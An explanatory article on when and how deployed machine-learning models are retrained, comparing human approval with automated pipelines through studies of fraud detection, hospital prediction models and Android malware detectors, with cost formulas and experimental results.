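# Human approval and automatic retraining of deployed machine-learning models: comparing the risks

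## What retraining involves and where people can take part

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction, until the predictions fit a set of past cases. An organisation then deploys the model. For example, a bank runs it on card payments, or a hospital runs it on patient records. The parameters usually stay fixed after deployment, while customers, patients and fraudsters keep changing. Retraining means changing a deployed model's parameters with newer data, and ranges from a small recalibration to training from scratch.

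Retraining a deployed model involves deciding when to retrain, which data to use, and whether the new version should replace the old one. People or software can make these decisions, or they can divide them. Waiting too long leaves a model making avoidable errors, and a bad retrain can replace a sound model with a worse one.

### Why deployed models lose accuracy

Write X for the inputs to a fraud model (amount, merchant, time of day) and Y for the correct answer (fraud or genuine). The cases a model receives follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

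P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of payment occurs, and P(Y | X) describes how likely a given payment is to be fraudulent. Either can change overnight or over months. If a bank signs up thousands of students, small late-night payments become more common, but each such payment may be no more suspicious than before. Researchers call this change in P(X) virtual drift, or covariate shift. If fraudsters switch from large purchases to small ones, P(Y | X) changes, and the same payment should get a different score. This change is called real drift. The two often occur together (*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, 2026). Detecting real drift typically requires labels, meaning recorded correct answers.

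Corrupted data can look just like drift. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium in the Upper Rhine region, gives an example in which an upstream system starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros after a software release. Every payment then looks a hundred times larger, though nothing about customers or fraud has changed. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, call adapting to such data "an error rather than a repair", because the model would learn the fault. Someone has to fix the pipeline instead of retraining the model.

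The word "drift" is most useful for changes that lower accuracy, since many changes do not. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened a public set of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted between the first half and the second, but accuracy did not consistently fall. An alarm based on the inputs alone would have prompted a retrain that the model did not need.

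*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measures the effect of such a mistake using simulated data streams. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. When only the inputs changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896 and used 2,000 labels. The second result depends on the set-up, in which the old model still worked on the new inputs. If a model had learned little about some kinds of input and those became common, it could fail badly, and retraining would then help.

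A model's measured performance can change because it is used differently, even when the model and the world have changed little. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and rose to 136 from February 2021, after the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among patients like those in the original group, the figure stayed at about 22. Software that monitored only the overall figure could easily have wrongly flagged the model as failing.

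### How common is the problem?

The most quoted figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They took 32 datasets and four standard types of model, which makes 128 pairs, and simulated deployments at random dates. Each simulated model trained on one year of data up to a date t₀ and then made predictions for a period dT days later. The measure was the ratio of the later error to the error at the start:

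E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is mean squared error, so a ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported degradation over time in 91% of the pairs.

The paper states no cut-off for counting a pair as degraded, so the 91% figure mixes mild cases with severe ones and does not mean that 91% of deployed models fail. Fifteen of the 32 datasets are flight delays at different US airports, eleven are share prices, four come from hospital clinics and two are weather series, so they are far from 32 independent tests. All the models predict quantities, so the figure does not cover yes-or-no tasks such as fraud detection. However, the researchers left out any dataset with abrupt changes, which probably makes the figure lower than it would be in less stable conditions.

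How well accuracy held up over time depended heavily on the model. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. An operator therefore has to measure the model's errors as well as monitor the data.

The experiment did not test whether retraining would have been safe. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) does support retraining as a remedy, since models retrained at regular intervals did much better on average than models left alone. But no person approved or rejected anything in either study. Both provide evidence about the drawbacks of keeping an ageing model, but not about how well people or software choose its replacement.

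### The loop, followed through one fraud model

Steidl, Felderer and Ramler (2023), in *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed 151 sources on how organisations build and update models and sorted the work into four broad stages, from data handling to system operations. For the question of who decides, five steps are more convenient:

1. Trigger: an alarm, a schedule or a person starts a cycle.
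2. Data and labels: the operator gathers recent cases and their correct answers.
3. Training: a computation produces a candidate, a new version that has not yet replaced the incumbent, the version now serving users.
4. Testing: software or people compare the candidate with the incumbent or with a fixed standard.
5. Release with monitoring: the candidate takes over, and the operator watches for trouble.

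Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a real system in enough detail to trace its retraining cycle. They worked with a payments company and used data from more than 75 million online card transactions, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent.

Customers and fraudsters constantly change their habits, so the classifier retrains on a schedule every evening, when enough new labels have come in.

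Some of those labels come from investigators. Each day the model ranks the transactions by risk, and investigators check the riskiest cards, about 100 in the experiments. They telephone the cardholders and mark each payment as genuine or fraudulent. The other payments get their labels later. Some customers dispute a charge after reading their statement, and payments that nobody disputes count as genuine after a set period, which can be about a month. The time between a prediction and the arrival of its correct answer is called the label delay. The investigators' labels arrive sooner, but they cover only the cards the model ranked as riskiest, so the model's outputs shape its next training data and create a feedback loop.

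Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on the investigators' recent labels and another on the older labels, which take longer to arrive, then average the two scores. If all the labels were pooled, the older ones would outweigh the recent ones. They also compared two classifiers, each trained on about a week of completely labelled data, one from the latest week and the other from seven days earlier. The classifier trained on the more recent data did better, but no real bank has complete and immediate labels.

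Testing is difficult on a daily retraining cycle. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), large payment processors commonly run a candidate model alongside the current one before switching to it, and evaluation periods of 120 days or more are common for fraud models. A bank that retrains nightly and releases each model the next morning cannot first observe it for four months. It has to test on the few labels that arrive quickly, test on older cases, or release less often.

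In the published algorithm, the classifier trained at the end of one day ranks the next day's payments, with no approval step in between. An operator could add one, or could first send the new classifier a small share of traffic (a canary release) and restore the old version if something goes wrong (a rollback). With or without these safeguards, investigators soon learn from their calls how many alerts were false, but they don't learn of a missed fraud until a customer complains.

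### Kinds of update

The training step can change a little or a lot. Recalibration leaves the model's internal workings alone and corrects its output. If a hospital model predicts a 10% risk for patients of whom only 5% fall ill, a common correction is

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

where p is the old probability, p′ the corrected one, logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and new data supply the two numbers a and b. As long as b is positive, the order of the cases stays the same. Recalibration can therefore repair risks that are too high across the board, but it cannot move a new type of fraud from the bottom of the list to the top.

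Partial updating changes some of the parameters and keeps the rest. One version of the fraud system consists of many small classifiers, each trained on a different day, so an update can add the newest and drop the oldest. Full batch retraining fits the whole model from scratch on a chosen window of data. When Vela and colleagues trained a network on three months of weather data instead of a year, its errors rose and fell with the seasons and peaked higher. But a longer window includes older data that may no longer apply.

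Davis and colleagues (2022) warn that retraining on recent patients discards what the existing model had learned, can overfit (learn chance patterns in a small sample), and may do no better than recalibration, which changes the model less. The danger is greatest for small hospitals.

In online learning, the model updates its parameters whenever the correct answer for a case arrives, so there are no separate retraining cycles. Dasari compared retraining schedules with and without such updates, in simulations with a simple linear model. With the updates, none of 54 comparisons showed a practically significant difference between retraining on a schedule and never running a full retrain. Without them, accuracy after the drift differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the schedule. The simulations assumed that correct answers arrive immediately, but a fraud team has to wait for them.

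Online learning also changes what a person can approve. A reviewer can inspect the one candidate that a nightly batch produces, but not each of the thousands of versions a day produced by a model that changes with every payment. For such a model, the reviewer can at most approve the learning procedure, limit how far the parameters may move, or inspect a frozen copy of the model at intervals.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

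People use "in the loop" for quite different jobs. A fraud investigator who phones cardholders is in the loop but never sees a candidate model. An analyst who notices a rising error rate and orders a retrain is in the loop at the trigger. A risk officer who must sign off before release can stop a version. An engineer who watches an automatic release can cancel it, but it goes ahead if the engineer does nothing. The system alerts other staff only when a test fails or an input looks broken.

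Just triggering retraining can involve several groups. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes hospitals where experts watch for planned changes, such as a new coding standard, and adapt models beforehand. Monitoring software detects unannounced, gradual declines in performance. Clinicians report predictions that have stopped making sense, and hospitals have long relied on these reports by default. The paper recommends keeping them as a last resort, because by then users have already encountered errors and may have lost trust in the model.

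A scheme from research on aviation and other control systems helps distinguish these roles. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argues that designers can automate each to a different degree. Its scale for decisions has ten levels, starting at level 1, where the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 it acts first and informs people afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it decides and acts without any human involvement.

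Applied to retraining, the scale gives a separate reading for each step:

| Step | Person decides (levels 1–4) | Software needs consent or allows a veto (5–6) | Software acts alone (7–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Analyst reads error reports and orders a retrain | Alarm proposes a retrain; analyst confirms | Nightly schedule starts the job |
| Data and labels | Investigator labels each alerted card | Software proposes labels; investigator confirms | Undisputed payments become "genuine" after a set period |
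| Training | Engineer chooses data window and settings | Software proposes settings; engineer confirms | Job runs with stored settings |
| Testing | Analyst weighs candidate against incumbent | Software proposes a verdict; analyst can overrule it | Release gate, a set of automatic tests, passes or rejects the candidate |
| Release and monitoring | Risk officer decides and engineer installs | Candidate goes live after approval, or unless someone objects in time | Software releases the candidate and handles rollback |

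The fraud system falls in the right-hand column for its trigger, training and release. Its labelling falls in two columns because investigators judge the alerted cards, while the rest are labelled automatically after a set time. A single grade for the whole pipeline would hide this difference. Steidl and colleagues mention one such scale, with five levels from manual to fully automated. It is useful for describing how mature an engineering team is, but it does not show a bank which decision a person still makes.

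### Three arrangements, and the option of doing nothing

Under human approval, a person must approve each retrained model before it goes live, though software may still start the retraining, train the model and run every test. Under fully automated retraining, software does all of this and also releases the new model, without a human decision in any cycle. In a shared arrangement, software handles routine cycles, while people keep certain decisions or step in under set conditions, such as a large change in the model's behaviour. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, makes a related distinction between modifications that software makes automatically and those that need human input.

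By these definitions, the published fraud algorithm is close to fully automated because nobody judges the new model, even though investigators judge payments every day.

An organisation can also leave the incumbent in place, and this is what happens by default whenever a review drags on. Vela and colleagues describe practitioners as choosing between two evils, skipping retraining or accepting liability for what an automatic retrain might do, and reported in 2022 that high-risk fields such as healthcare had preferred to avoid automated retraining. But an unchanged model goes on making decisions. The errors it makes while a needed update waits add up to the staleness loss. For a delay of D days, a rough estimate is

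L = Σ nₜ · (e_incumbent,t − e_candidate,t) · c, summed over days t = 1 to D

where nₜ is the number of predictions on day t, the two e terms are the error rates of the incumbent and the candidate, and c is the average cost of an error. Suppose the incumbent misses five more frauds a day than the candidate would. A two-week approval queue then lets through 70 extra frauds. If the candidate is the worse model, the difference turns negative and the same two weeks have protected the bank's customers.

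Nobody knows for certain on the day of the decision whether the new model is better or worse than the current one. In the fraud system, most of the labels needed to tell arrive up to a month later, whether a risk officer or a release gate made the decision.

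## Deciding when to retrain

The fraud system retrains every evening, whether or not anything has changed. Other operators retrain when an alarm signals a shift in the data, when measured accuracy falls, or when someone on the team decides to. These triggers need different information, and each can start a retrain too late or for no good reason.

### Four triggers

To retrain on a fixed schedule, a team only has to choose an interval. If the world changes just after a retrain, the model stays out of date for almost a whole interval, plus the time it takes to train and install a new version. A fixed schedule also triggers retraining when little has changed, which achieves little. However, Steidl and colleagues point out that it makes computing capacity easier to plan. They reviewed the literature and interviewed nine practitioners, one of whom ran the pipeline once a week.

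A drift alarm is a statistical test on recent data. A test on the inputs needs no labels, so it can react before any correct answers arrive, but inputs often shift without harming accuracy. Other tests use the model's errors, so they need labels. ADWIN, a common choice, keeps a window of recent results and raises an alarm when the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain. It can raise many false alarms when the event of interest is rare. When Dasari tried it on card payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, false alarms used up the entire retraining allowance in 51 of 54 configurations.

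A measured fall in accuracy is the most direct evidence that a model needs attention. The operator sets a limit on the error rate over recent cases and retrains when errors exceed it. If labels arrive a month late, however, an alarm today reflects the model's performance a month ago. The limit is also hard to set. In one experiment, Dasari used a limit of 27% for a model whose normal error rate was 23.8%, and measured errors over 200 cases at a time. An error rate measured on 200 cases has a standard deviation of about three percentage points (√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200)) from chance alone. False alarms were therefore close to inevitable, because the limit was barely one standard deviation above normal. Measuring over 2,000 cases would cut the standard deviation to about one point, but the alarm would take longer to react.

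In hospitals, treatment can distort measurements of a model's accuracy. Suppose a model warns that a patient will probably vomit after surgery, and the anaesthetist gives a drug that prevents it. The record then shows a wrong prediction, although the warning was useful. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examines this problem in simulations, including how clinicians' trust in a model affects the chance of detecting a real decline in its performance.

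A person can act on information that no test covers. One practitioner interviewed by Steidl and colleagues mentioned European privacy law, under which a model should arguably stop using data that users have asked the company to delete, even if its accuracy is fine. But people need time and usable reports. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, links badly set thresholds to alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many unhelpful alarms that they stop responding properly. They may then start a necessary retrain very late.

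### Is a retrain worth its cost?

None of these triggers asks whether retraining would pay. Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update as an investment. Its gain is the reduction in loss until the next update:

G = Σ [loss of old model on case t − loss of new model on case t]

The operator should update only if the expected value of G exceeds the cost of the update, measured in the same units. The loss can be a simple count of errors, or it can weight some errors more heavily, such as telling a seriously ill patient that they are healthy. This cost includes computing, obtaining labels, moving data, and any predictions delayed because the machines are busy.

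Žliobaitė and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose sensors report every second. A model that updated with every reading would do so more than 30 million times a year, while real changes, such as a new supplier, might occur about once a year. Such a plant rarely lacks computing power, but it has few correct answers for the model to learn from, because getting one often requires someone to analyse a sample in a laboratory. To measure the gain from retraining, the operator can keep the old model running beside the new one and compare their errors.

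Rough cost estimates are enough to start with. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives an example in which one retrain costs about $1,000, including engineers' time and an allowance for the risk of a bad release, and an outdated model costs $500 a day. Retraining is then worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days. The paper recommends doubling and halving each figure to see whether the decision changes. Halving the daily loss to $250, for example, would raise the threshold to four days.

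The best trigger can also depend on how much computing time and instability matter. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) ranks updating policies by their average error plus penalties for computing time and instability. Fixed schedules ranked first for most combinations of low and moderate penalties. Monitoring forecast errors ranked first only when both penalties were close to zero. When the penalty for computing time was very high, the best policy was to refit the model's parameters without reconsidering its form.

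### Forecasting the benefit

The difficulty with the investment rule is that the operator has to decide before knowing how well either model will perform. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast this performance along with its uncertainty. They write the cost of a schedule over T periods as

C = α · R + Σ eₜ, summed over periods t = 1 to T

where R is the number of retrains and eₜ is the expected error rate of whichever model is in service in period t. The ratio α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If α is 0.1, a retrain pays for itself by lowering the error rate by ten percentage points for one period, or by one point for ten periods.

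Regol and colleagues also derive a ceiling on how many retrains can be worthwhile:

R ≤ T − √(α / L)

L is the largest difference in error rate between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. With eight periods, an L of 0.01 and an α of 0.1, the ceiling on the number of retrains is 4.8, so more than four retrains cannot be optimal. If α is 0.9 instead, the ceiling is negative and the optimal choice is not to retrain.

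Within that limit, their method makes a decision in each period:

1. Collect the error rates of past models on the data from different periods. The main experiments started with a history of only about seven periods.
2. Fit a simple linear regression that predicts an error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted.
3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution between 0 and 1, so that the forecast includes its own uncertainty. The forecasts cover models that do not exist yet.
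4. Add up the possible costs to the end of the horizon, once for retraining now and once for keeping the incumbent. Both totals include any later retrains that the same rule would order.
5. Compare the two totals at a chosen quantile and retrain if the figure for retraining is lower. When new results arrive, refit the regression and repeat.

Regol and colleagues compared the 95% quantile of each choice's cost, which shows how high that cost could plausibly be. Suppose keeping the old model has a median cost of 2.0 and a 95% quantile of 3.2, while retraining has a median of 2.2 and a 95% quantile of 2.6. Retraining is the better choice under this rule because it lowers the risk of a much higher cost, even though its typical cost is slightly higher.

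The researchers tested the method on five real datasets and two artificial ones. The real tasks were predicting electricity prices in New South Wales, predicting flight delays, detecting fake reviews on Yelp, predicting which game reviews would become top critiques, and identifying animals in wildlife photographs. They compared the method with others, including drift alarms and CARA, an earlier cost-aware method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). Each method received a single score combining its total cost across a range of values of α, with lower scores being better.

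Their method had the best score on six of the seven datasets. They claim all seven in the abstract, but on flight delays CARA did slightly better (2.275 against 2.287), and the difference was statistically significant. Their method's score was 18% lower than the next best on wildlife photographs and 5% lower on electricity prices, but on Yelp the two best scores were almost the same (0.1293 and 0.1294).

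In the electricity results, the method retrained less often when the cost of retraining was higher. With α at 0.9, it retrained 0.1 times on average, and a schedule computed with perfect knowledge of the future did not retrain at all. With α at 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times and reached 75% accuracy, while the perfect-knowledge schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it does not account for cost.

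*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a post by the payments company Cash App, whose staff helped develop the method, explains that a team needs only a rough value of α and some records of past performance. Someone still has to choose α and should include the cost of checking a new model. Regol and colleagues note that extensive validation in high-stakes settings raises α. A compulsory review therefore makes each retrain more expensive, so the cheapest schedule has fewer retrains.

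### When retrains are few and slow

The forecasting method assumes that a new model can be used immediately. Dasari tested simpler triggers when there is a delay. The artificial data streams had 10,000 cases, with drift starting halfway through, and the operator was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrains. In the main experiments, a new model took between 11 and 520 cases to train and install. During that time, the old model kept making predictions and no other retrain could start. The study included 3,933 runs, counting those on two real datasets about network intrusions and loan defaults.

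As the previous section described, the choice of trigger mattered only when the model stayed fixed between retrains. These are the average accuracies of such fixed models after drift began in the artificial streams:

| Trigger | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Limit on error rate | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN drift alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
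| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a calendar schedule clearly performed best under sudden and gradual drift. Retraining when the error passed a limit performed best when the data switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, but its lead was not statistically significant. Calendar retraining also had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets. On network intrusions, it averaged 84%, compared with 76% for the error limit and 71% for ADWIN. These averages come from only three versions of each real dataset.

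The error limit performed worse mainly because of false alarms. When new models took little time to install, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none afterwards, when they would have helped. Slower installation raised its accuracy under sudden drift from 49% to 72% because the wait kept it from wasting its whole retraining budget. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift because errors rose too slowly to trigger it, and it used only 30% of its budget.

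These results probably understate how well error-based triggers can work. The limit was too close to the normal error rate, and each false alarm used up one of a fixed number of retrains. An operator with a flexible budget would waste some money but could still retrain when the drift came. Someone watching the system might also notice several pointless retrains in a row and raise the limit. However, a label delay, which the simulations left out, would slow the two error-based triggers further without delaying scheduled retrains.

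The experiment also shows how a slow release process can disrupt a schedule. With 20 retrains planned at intervals of 500 cases and a delay of 520 cases, every second retrain came due while the previous one was still in progress, so only about ten took place. An approval queue would have the same effect. If a team plans to retrain weekly but takes eight days to review each candidate, and does not start another until the review is finished, it gets a new model every two weeks.

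The accuracy lost to delay depended on how often conditions changed. Between the shortest and longest of the main delays, the accuracy of calendar-based retraining fell by less than one percentage point under sudden or gradual drift, but by 4.9 points under recurring drift. Under recurring drift, a new model could spend half of its useful life waiting for release.

### A trigger that learns from its results

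An operator could also let software learn when to retrain. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, use a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses an action in light of current conditions and learns from the reward. Their agent, which they call DARE, can update the model or wait. It picks the action with the higher score:

score = expected reward + 0.25 × uncertainty about that reward

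The second term makes the agent occasionally choose an action it has rarely tried. The reward rises when the model's performance improves and falls as computing time increases. The agent also receives a fixed penalty for each update and a small bonus for waiting when drift is low.

Valli V and Ji replayed 120,000 flight records in date order, in batches of 200. The model had to predict which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted delays that were correct with the share of late flights that the model caught. The agent updated the model in 1.6% of batches, or about nine times, and the model reached an F1 of 0.207. Updating every tenth batch gave 0.172, and updating when drift passed a threshold gave 0.155. The agent also used 88% less computing time for updates than the ten-batch schedule, and 31% less than a schedule that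 updated about as often.

However, the model was very poor. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a rule that flagged every flight would have an F1 of about 0.30, well above the agent's score. On balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5, the agent scored 0.506 and the ten-batch schedule 0.509. When labels arrived ten batches late, the agent made one fewer update and its F1 rose to 0.223. Valli V and Ji interpret this as robustness, but it may only mean that updates helped this model little. The experiment provides little evidence on whether the agent could time retraining for a useful model.

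When Valli V and Ji rewarded the agent for improvements in plain accuracy instead of F1, it made 169 updates instead of eight, and its F1 was lower. Nobody approves individual retrains in this system, but whoever defines the reward largely determines how often they happen.

### Why some teams keep manual triggers

Three of the nine practitioners interviewed by Steidl and colleagues in 2021 relied on people to decide whether there was enough data to retrain. One reason was that people who have to label the new data by hand already know when it is ready. The other was that the practitioners thought people were better at estimating whether a model needed retraining and whether the result would still meet users' needs. Two others described finding the right trigger as trial and error, and four of the nine worked with pipelines that were not fully automated.

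Automatic triggers also need maintenance. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners. Respondents often struggled with declining model performance, but they also described the extra work of learning, configuring and managing monitoring tools. A small team may find it easier to check a model every few weeks.

A data scientist can also investigate why performance fell. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, Brower-Sinning of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute describes the usual questions: how the new data differ from the old, which cases the model got wrong, what consequences those mistakes had, whether new groups of cases have appeared, and which data to use for the next version. Standard automatic retraining refits the same model to newer data without this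 analysis. She considers manual retraining effective but slow, expensive and dependent on scarce experts. Her project aimed to automate the initial analysis and pass the results to either a person or the retraining software.

The interviews and the survey explain why teams keep people involved, but they do not show that people time retraining better than software does. Neither compared retrains started by people with retrains started by software on the same model.

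### Survival models that updated themselves

COVID-19 provided an early case for fast automatic updating, because treatments, patients and the virus changed within months. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used the records of 34,912 patients from 12 New York hospitals to develop and test a model that estimated, on admission, a patient's chance of surviving 28 days. They trained it on patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, then ran it on the records of 25,677 later patients in date order. Survival rose from 77% among the early patients to 89% among the later ones, so a model fixed in April 2020 became far too pessimistic.

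After every 500 patients, the software compared predicted survival with actual survival for the most recent 2,000 and recalibrated the model if the average gap exceeded 0.03. Since nobody knows a patient's 28-day outcome at admission, Levy and colleagues applied each update to new patients only after the follow-up period had passed. They also tried a version with immediate outcomes and found that it made the results look too good.

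Updates reduced the average gap between predicted and actual survival from 0.119 to 0.016. Even the simplest correction, which shifts all the predictions up or down together, reduced it to 0.021. The updates did not improve the model's ability to rank patients by risk, but that ability had barely changed, so an alarm based on ranking alone would have missed the problem.

Levy and colleagues also calculated the net benefit of using the predictions for treatment decisions, counting correct warnings and subtracting a penalty for false ones. At many decision thresholds, using the model without updates did more harm than good, while the updated models mostly had a positive net benefit.

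A second hospital example supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* reports that a fixed calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery set off an alarm during the pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

The survival study was a simulation on past records, so no doctor acted on the updated predictions. Levy and colleagues also chose the window and the 0.03 limit partly by rerunning the simulation on data up to November 2021, which overlaps with the test period and may make the results look better than they should. They compared automatic updates with no updates, rather than with updates that a committee had approved a few weeks later, so the study makes a strong case for updating but a weaker one for doing so without human approval.

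### What a person adds, and what the wait costs

A person can anticipate planned changes and recognise broken data. People can also reject false alarms, and this benefit is possible to set against the cost of waiting. Suppose a share p of alarms are false, a retrain costs c, an outdated model costs s per day, and a reviewer who is always right takes D days to respond. The reviewer saves p · c per alarm on average and adds (1 − p) · s · D in staleness loss. Reviewing alarms therefore pays only if

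D < p · c / ((1 − p) · s)

At the earlier figures of $1,000 per retrain and $500 per day, the reviewer has to respond within two days to save money if half of all alarms are false. If nine in ten are false, the limit is 18 days, although fixing the alarm would probably be a better investment. A two-week wait after a genuine alarm costs $7,000, seven times the price of a retrain.

The calculation leaves out the reviewer's wages and mistakes, and including them would shorten the time limit. It also assumes that a needless retrain wastes money without making the model worse. If an alarm comes from corrupted data, retraining could do far more than $1,000 of damage, and a longer wait could be worthwhile. The framework in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* also allows for alerting staff or restoring an older version, each with its own cost.

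People can influence when a model is retrained without approving every update. Levy and colleagues suggest that a clinician or developer, ideally both, should periodically review the updates and check that the pipeline is working. The software could correct the survival predictions as soon as the outcomes came in, without waiting for a meeting.

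## Where the new training labels come from

To retrain, the operator needs recent cases with correct answers, which can come from people, recorded outcomes or a model. Recorded outcomes can arrive late. The survival software, for example, could not use a patient's outcome until 28 days after admission.

People can label a case soon after it arrives, but every label takes someone's time. Recorded outcomes, such as a disputed charge or a death in hospital, cost little because the organisation collects them anyway, but they often arrive late, and for some cases they never arrive. Companies that run language models also learn from how users respond to answers. A model can label thousands of cases immediately and at almost no cost, producing what researchers call pseudo-labels. The deployed model usually labels the data for its own next version, although a separate model, such as a language model,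 can do it instead.

Research on Android malware offers detailed evidence on both human labels and pseudo-labels. Thousands of new apps appear every month, far more than analysts can inspect. Researchers can test each approach on old apps in date order to see how well it would have worked.

### How a model reinforces its own errors

In the simplest form of pseudo-labelling, the model labels an app only when it is confident enough:

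pseudo-label = the class with the highest predicted probability, if that probability is at least τ; otherwise the app stays unlabelled

The next version trains on these labels as if they were correct. This can work well when the world changes slowly. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) illustrates this with two groups of points that gradually rotate. A classifier that never retrains gets most of the points wrong by the end. One that retrains on its own labels at each step still separates the two groups, because the points move only a little between steps and most of its labels are right.

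The method fails when the model is confidently wrong, and raising τ removes doubtful labels but not these mistakes. Suppose a new family of malware looks much like ordinary torch apps, and the detector gives it a 95% probability of being harmless. With τ at 0.9, the malware enters the training data labelled "harmless". The next version is then more confident about this family and may start to mislabel similar malware. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attack.

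The quality of pseudo-labels also depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half of 10,000 apps are malicious, it produces 4,500 correct malware labels and 250 wrong ones, so about 5% of its malware labels are wrong. If only 1,000 of the apps are malicious, the same detector produces 900 correct malware labels and 450 wrong ones, so a third are wrong.

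### DroidEvolver and its re-test

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *DroidEvolver*, presented an Android malware detector that updated itself without any human labels after its initial training. Xu (2018), in *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform*, describes how it works:

1. Several simple models train on the same labelled apps, each with a different learning algorithm. Xu expected that they would be unlikely to go out of date at the same time.
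2. When a new app arrives, the software compares it with a store of other apps, separately for each model. If the app looks too unfamiliar to a model, the software treats that model as ageing.
3. The other models take a weighted vote on whether the app is malicious, and the result becomes its pseudo-label.
4. The ageing models learn from the pseudo-label and add any new features they find in the app.

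Xu and colleagues trained the system on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the following five years. Its F1 (the measure used for the flight delays) started at 95.27% and fell by only about 1% a year on average.

However, slightly more than half of the apps in the study's dataset were malicious. In AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps, about 94% are harmless. The study's mix therefore made the test easier for a system that depends on its own labels, as the calculation above suggests.

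Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, repeated the evaluation of DroidEvolver after removing sources of bias, and found that its performance deteriorated quickly as it poisoned itself with its own pseudo-labels. They found flaws in how it generated pseudo-labels and how it learned from them, and built an improved version, DroidEvolver++. They still considered pseudo-labelling promising for teams that cannot label enough data by hand, but recommended using only high-quality pseudo-labels.

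The improved version, DroidEvolver++, did not solve the problem. In a comparison in *MORPH* (2024), it had an average F1 of 23.3%, and its updates lowered its score by 2.65% compared with leaving the models unchanged. The comparison with unchanged models is fair, but the 2019 and 2024 scores come from different apps, so the gap between them does not measure how much the original test overstated the system's performance.

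### What a small budget of human labels achieves

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) had analysts label a small number of apps each month. They trained a detector on about 30,500 apps from 2012, used the first half of 2013 to choose its settings, and tested it on apps from July 2013 to December 2018. Nine in ten apps were harmless. Without updates, the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

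The software chooses which apps the analysts label. It learns to place similar apps close together, then compares each new app's predicted label with the known labels of the nearest older apps. An app that falls between malware and harmless apps gets a high uncertainty score, and the analysts label the apps with the highest scores. The existing model then continues training with the new labels included. In one case, this method selected apps from the family that accounted for the most missed malware, while the best earlier method did not.

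Chen and colleagues tried four monthly budgets and repeated the experiment on newer apps from AndroZoo:

| Labels per month | Malware missed, 2013–2018 | False alarms, 2013–2018 | Malware missed, 2020–2021 | False alarms, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 0.52% | 27.7% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 0.44% | 27.4% | 0.41% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 0.48% | 27.7% | 0.39% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 0.50% | 21.5% | 0.31% |

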